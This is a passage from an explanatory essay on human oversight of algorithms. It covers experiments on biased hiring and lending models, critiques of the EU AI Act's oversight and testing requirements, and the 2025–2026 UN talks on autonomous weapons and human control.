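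The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. The generic models favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

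Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic counted towards an applicant's grade, so users of the generic model could see a man gain and a woman lose points for their gender. The researchers also told these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. In iPRAW's terms, the users had the understanding and the means to intervene.

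Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and also disadvantaged Italians. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

But the professionals didn't follow either model much. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible because people who often overrule a model for their own reasons can still fail to correct the discriminatory part of its advice. German participants tended to prefer German applicants and Italian participants tended to prefer Italian ones, and the fair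 model did not remove this bias.

The experiment's incentives make its result less surprising. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the model, including the discriminatory one. Nobody asked them to prevent discrimination. So the study shows that a warning and a free choice are not enough to prevent it when following the model pays more. It doesn't show what a trained overseer with clear instructions and an employer's backing would do. The incentive is realistic, though. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override the software.

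A simulated hiring test at the University of Washington found stronger effects. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices followed the bias in the recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control their level of bias, so some were probably cruder than a real product's.

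Both experiments support the order of preference in Article 9. In the Joint Research Centre's study, removing gender from the model helped women more than showing people that the model used it. Removing a characteristic isn't always enough, because others can stand in for it. The fair models kept income, for example, which may differ between men and women.

### Can people do what the Act expects of them?

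Ben Green, an American researcher, examined policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He thought the policies also do harm, because the presence of a human makes a flawed algorithm look safe and gives vendors and agencies somebody else to blame. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

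Others have made similar criticisms of the AI Act. Walter (2023), in a policy brief written before the Act was final, argued that lawmakers should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. He cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes oversight is effective without offering evidence, and leaves standards bodies to work out what that means. They add that people can't meaningfully oversee some systems in real time, such as language models that make changes to complex software, because even the developers often can't foresee their effects.

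Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who rescued their automated cars and child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. The child welfare experts presumably had information about a family that the algorithm lacked. An overseer who has only the software's inputs, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, can contribute much less. The Act could reasonably require providers to state what extra information their overseers will have.

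Green's critics could also point out that people discriminate without AI, as the professionals in the experiment did before any software advised them. A hiring system should therefore be judged by comparing recruiters who use it with recruiters who don't, and an imperfect overseer may still be better than none. This is a good reply to anyone who would ban such systems because oversight is weak, but not to Green, who asks for evidence about each system before anyone adopts it.

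The most promising answer is in Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The tests must check that a system complies with the requirements in that section of the Act, including Article 14. If regulators take this literally, a provider will have to measure whether people can oversee its system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive trials of how effective the oversight is. The supermarket would easily pass a checklist, since it has trained recruiters, a halt control and a log.

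The company could learn more from a small trial. It could mix 50 invented applications from clearly suitable people into the proposed rejections and count how many of those 50 rejections its recruiters overturn. If they overturned 40, the true rate at which they catch such mistakes would probably be between about 67 and 89 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish good oversight from a formality. Invented cases may be easier to spot than the software's real mistakes, so the result would somewhat overstate how well the recruiters do in practice.

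However, the duty to test falls on the provider, which tests before the sale with volunteers who may have four minutes per application and a quiet room. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor how the system operates, but not to measure how often its own staff catch a mistake. The supermarket's recruiters normally have one minute per application, and nobody has to test how well they catch mistakes at that pace unless the instructions tell the supermarket to repeat the trial with them.

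## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and they also have to decide how much to require of the people who build a system and how much of those who use it. In September 2026 they agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, but only after dropping much of what earlier drafts would have required of the builders.

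### How the talks came to turn on human control

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets by comparing what its sensors detect with a stored description, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A Patriot air defense system in automatic mode fits this definition, but a drone whose pilot picks every target remotely does not.

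International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements in advance for every attack it might carry out, whereas a soldier with a rifle can make them about one target at one moment.

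The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons began work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. At the 2021 review conference, most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this.

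Two years later the members agreed, without objection, that the group should formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore debate the wording of rules for more than two years without deciding whether there would be any rules. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reviewed its work at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and from its second session it worked on a draft called the rolling text.

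Governments at the talks could agree on the need for human control, since even those that reject new law accept that people must control these weapons, but they disagreed about what that means. Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control", while the United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "context-appropriate" allowed for weapons that need different supervision, such as the interceptor and the counterattacking weapon that iPRAW describes. The Lieber Institute reports that the United States still opposed using the phrase as a fixed formula.

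### Controls set before the attack

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), identifies three things people can control: the weapon, its environment and the user's interaction with the weapon.

| Control on | Example | Design or use |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | It attacks only radars and switches itself off after an hour | Design if the maker fixes the limits, use if the commander sets them for each mission |
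| The environment | Troops use it only on open sea, or keep civilians out of the area | Use |
| The user's interaction with the weapon | A crew member watches and can call off the attack | Both, because the maker supplies the display and the radio link, and the armed force supplies the crew member |

The first two can work without anybody watching. For instance, after the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors, which would have changed the environment so that crews had fewer friendly aircraft to misjudge.

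iPRAW used the term "boxed autonomy" for an attack that relies on limits of this sort alone. People set the safeguards beforehand, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and nobody supervises while the weapon operates inside the box. An armed force might want this because an enemy is jamming its radio links, or because the attack is too fast to supervise. It gives up any chance to intervene, so everything depends on what the commander knew at the start.

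The panel cautioned that limits in time and space do not make the system itself more predictable. Suppose a munition mistakes one civilian lorry in 50 for a military one. If it meets five civilian lorries during an hour in its box, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent.

If the munition roamed for a day and met 200 lorries, the chance of a wrong attack would be about 98 per cent. The small box greatly reduces that chance, but only because the munition meets fewer lorries. If dust in the air raised its error rate to one in five and the testers had never discovered this, the chance of a wrong attack in the same box would be 67 per cent, and the commander who drew the box would have no way of knowing. A limit of one attack per mission would cap the damage, but it wouldn't make the munition better at recognising lorries.

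iPRAW's warning that a seller cannot guarantee how much control a buyer will exercise matters a great deal here, because the buyer draws the box. A maker can build in a maximum of one hour, but it can't stop the buyer from choosing a market town. The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), at least told states not to make or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully. On 3 September 2026 the chair removed what appears to be the same clause. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and that "should" might weaken duties that already exist, according to a machine transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to deal with transfers and the risk that weapons end up with somebody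 other than the buyer.

### From the December draft to the September report

The chair circulated another rolling text in June and draft reports in July and on 3 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists them all among the meeting's documents. Delegates were still bargaining on the evening of Friday 4 September, when the chair proposed to "stop the clock". They adopted the report after midnight, but it is officially dated 4 September.

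The chair, several delegations and Human Rights Watch have since described what the adopted report contains and what was cut from it. Their accounts differ from the December text on control as follows.

| Subject | Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons count | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator | Those "capable of" this, except where people have themselves determined the specific targets |
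| The basic requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| The law it serves | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethics | Commanders give due regard to ethical considerations | No reference |
| Mission parameters | The weapon can't change them significantly without human intervention | Absent, according to France |
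| Design | States take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | No reference to design and development |
| Understanding the weapon | People understand its capabilities, limits and likely effects, through tests and training | Its use and anticipated effects "can be understood", with details of testing left for later |
| Modified weapons | A fresh legal review after significant changes | Left for later |

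Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The chair's summary refers to the law "applicable in armed conflict". Human rights law also applies in war to some extent, so governments that want it included may argue that this phrase still covers it.

The basic requirement changed subtly. In a statement on 1 September, published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The wording that the United States later praised attaches it only to "judgment". Italy's delegate added that people exercise the control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a munition's limits and then stops supervising it exercises control indirectly, so this reading would allow boxed autonomy. Allowing it may be right for a weapon that attacks only incoming shells. But "indirectly"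 has no obvious lower limit, so how much control people keep would depend on the accompanying measures.

The clause on mission parameters was one of those measures, and its loss is probably the most serious for boxed autonomy. It would have prevented the weapon from changing its own limits, for example by learning during the mission to treat a wider range of vehicles as targets. A United Nations transcript shows that the clause was still in the draft on the afternoon of 4 September, when Türkiye stated for the record that the clause did not prevent a weapon from navigating or protecting itself within limits a person had authorised. The following week France listed the clause among the matters missing from the report, so it must have been removed in the last few hours of the session.

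The losses that France and Human Rights Watch named don't include the requirement that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it deactivates itself. However, Panama complained more generally that the report lacks guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice.

### A target chosen nine hours ago

The new exception in the definition is also relevant to situational understanding. On 4 September the chair said that, as he understood it, a weapon can fall outside the definition if the people planning an attack have picked out the particular formation it attacks, but is autonomous if they have only described a category, such as tanks, and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it.

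If an officer identifies a column of six armoured vehicles and launches a munition that takes nine hours to find it, the crews may have surrendered by then, or the column may have stopped beside a hospital. The officer chose the targets, but his information about them is nine hours old. Ireland had objected earlier in the week that an operator's assessment gets worse the longer the system operates (United Nations transcript). Brazil had proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. The understanding that the chair read out contains no time limit.

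The exception has a reasonable purpose. Without it, the definition might cover guided missiles that armed forces have used for decades against targets people selected, and some governments would have refused to agree to that. New Zealand interpreted the exception narrowly and treated the excepted weapons as still subject to other safeguards. That seems sensible, but one delegation's interpretation doesn't bind the others.

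### How much control by design is left

Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December text supports the claim about design and development, because its section on control ends by requiring states to consider the rules when they design and develop weapons.

The other four words do not appear in the December text, but they were in the draft by 1 September, when Human Rights Watch asked delegates to keep them. Two days later the chair acknowledged that one paragraph used terms that some delegations did not regard as settled in humanitarian law, and said he had added explanations in the hope of saving it. Armenia thanked him that day for keeping the safeguards on reliability. The September report dropped these four requirements from that week's draft.

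Each of the four requires something a commander can't add afterwards. A weapon is traceable only if it records what its sensors detected and why it fired, so engineers have to build in a recorder. No amount of operator training will make a weapon reliable if it misidentifies lorries in dusty air.

Some control by design remains indirectly. The chair says the measures for reducing risk are relevant at various stages of a weapon's life and are based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and effects. An armed force can hardly meet that requirement if the weapon's maker did not consider it. The report apparently also keeps legal reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would be lawful. In the December text, these reviews begin when the government studies or develops the weapon, so a reviewer could send back a design that has no means of limiting an attack.

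Each government reviews its own weapons, and Türkiye insisted that it would do so only according to its own obligations. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty that requires such reviews. The AI Act specifies what a provider's product must let an overseer do, including halt it. Under the report, a weapons maker must infer such requirements from the duties of the armed force that buys the weapon. If the weapon cannot be supervised, the armed force will usually discover this after paying for it.

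### Washington's own rule

According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States wanted flexibility in the text on human judgement. The United States already has detailed guidelines. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

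The directive's design requirements are more specific than anything in the December text. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request more input from the operator. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the state of the system and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomous functions can and can't do, and the armed services must keep the training and procedures under review. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

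Almost all of this would have helped a Patriot crew in 2003. The requirement to break off or ask for input also addresses a weakness of boxed autonomy by specifying what a weapon must do when it reaches the edge of its box. But the directive doesn't say what level of judgement is appropriate. The Pentagon can revise it without consulting other countries, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

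The United States helped to remove references to design from the international text despite having these rules itself. It may object to an international obligation rather than to the engineering. American engineers and a foreign court could interpret a term such as "explainable" differently. The American delegation said in September that the group had run out of time on some subjects, including when to review modified weapons, and asked for smaller groups of legal and technical experts to work on them. That is a fair point, since delegates rewrote the text overnight, but it is a less persuasive reason for removing the design clause, which had been in the draft since at least December.

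### Objections to new law, and the case for a treaty

Russia says that humanitarian law already applies in full and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to decide on its form and methods. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. That could be true of particular weapons, such as one that recognises a tank better than a frightened soldier. Checking this would require measuring how often the weapon is wrong, and the requirements of reliability and traceability would have helped with that.

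Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It holds that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control at every phase. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards binding law. That opposition is political, but there is a good practical reason not to require constant, direct control. A crew can't approve each shot at a salvo of missiles, so a rule that required this would forbid defences that nobody proposes to ban.

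Human control can also fall between constant control and none. The December text listed limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks, which a crew can set before the missiles arrive. ICRC (2026) wanted to keep all the elements in the draft and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, along with a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as a tank or a radar station. A civilian lorry can become a lawful target when it carries ammunition, but a sensor that recognises lorries can't tell what is inside. The restriction would therefore confine these weapons to objects whose appearance largely shows whether they can be lawfully attacked, although their surroundings also matter, as when a tank is parked next to a school.

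By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, including a majority of CCW members (70 of 128). Austria said a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing. Switzerland called the report a starting point and wanted the missing elements discussed again. During the expert group's final session, before the report was finished, Bangladesh had argued that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security, and that if they delayed negotiations, changes in technology and strategy could overtake what they had already agreed.

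These states could write a treaty without the objectors and restore every clause on design that the consensus removed. Human Rights Watch suggested such a treaty in 2021 and pointed to the bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States presumably wouldn't. For that reason, South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere, although it wants negotiations. A weaker text that covers the main military powers may do more for control than a strong one that leaves them out, provided those powers change what they do because of it. So far, the text contains few demands beyond what they say they already do.

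### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, and opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. Some delegations even objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

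The new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. It goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group produced only elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before, Anews reports.

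The General Assembly decides by majority, so 163 states could prevail there. The expert group in Geneva works by consensus, so a smaller number of states could not prevail there, and that rule will continue. France wants the group to return to the limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters, the testing of weapons and the review of modified weapons. The United States has also asked for more work on modifications. These are largely questions of design, and any new wording will need the agreement of the governments that would not accept the earlier version.
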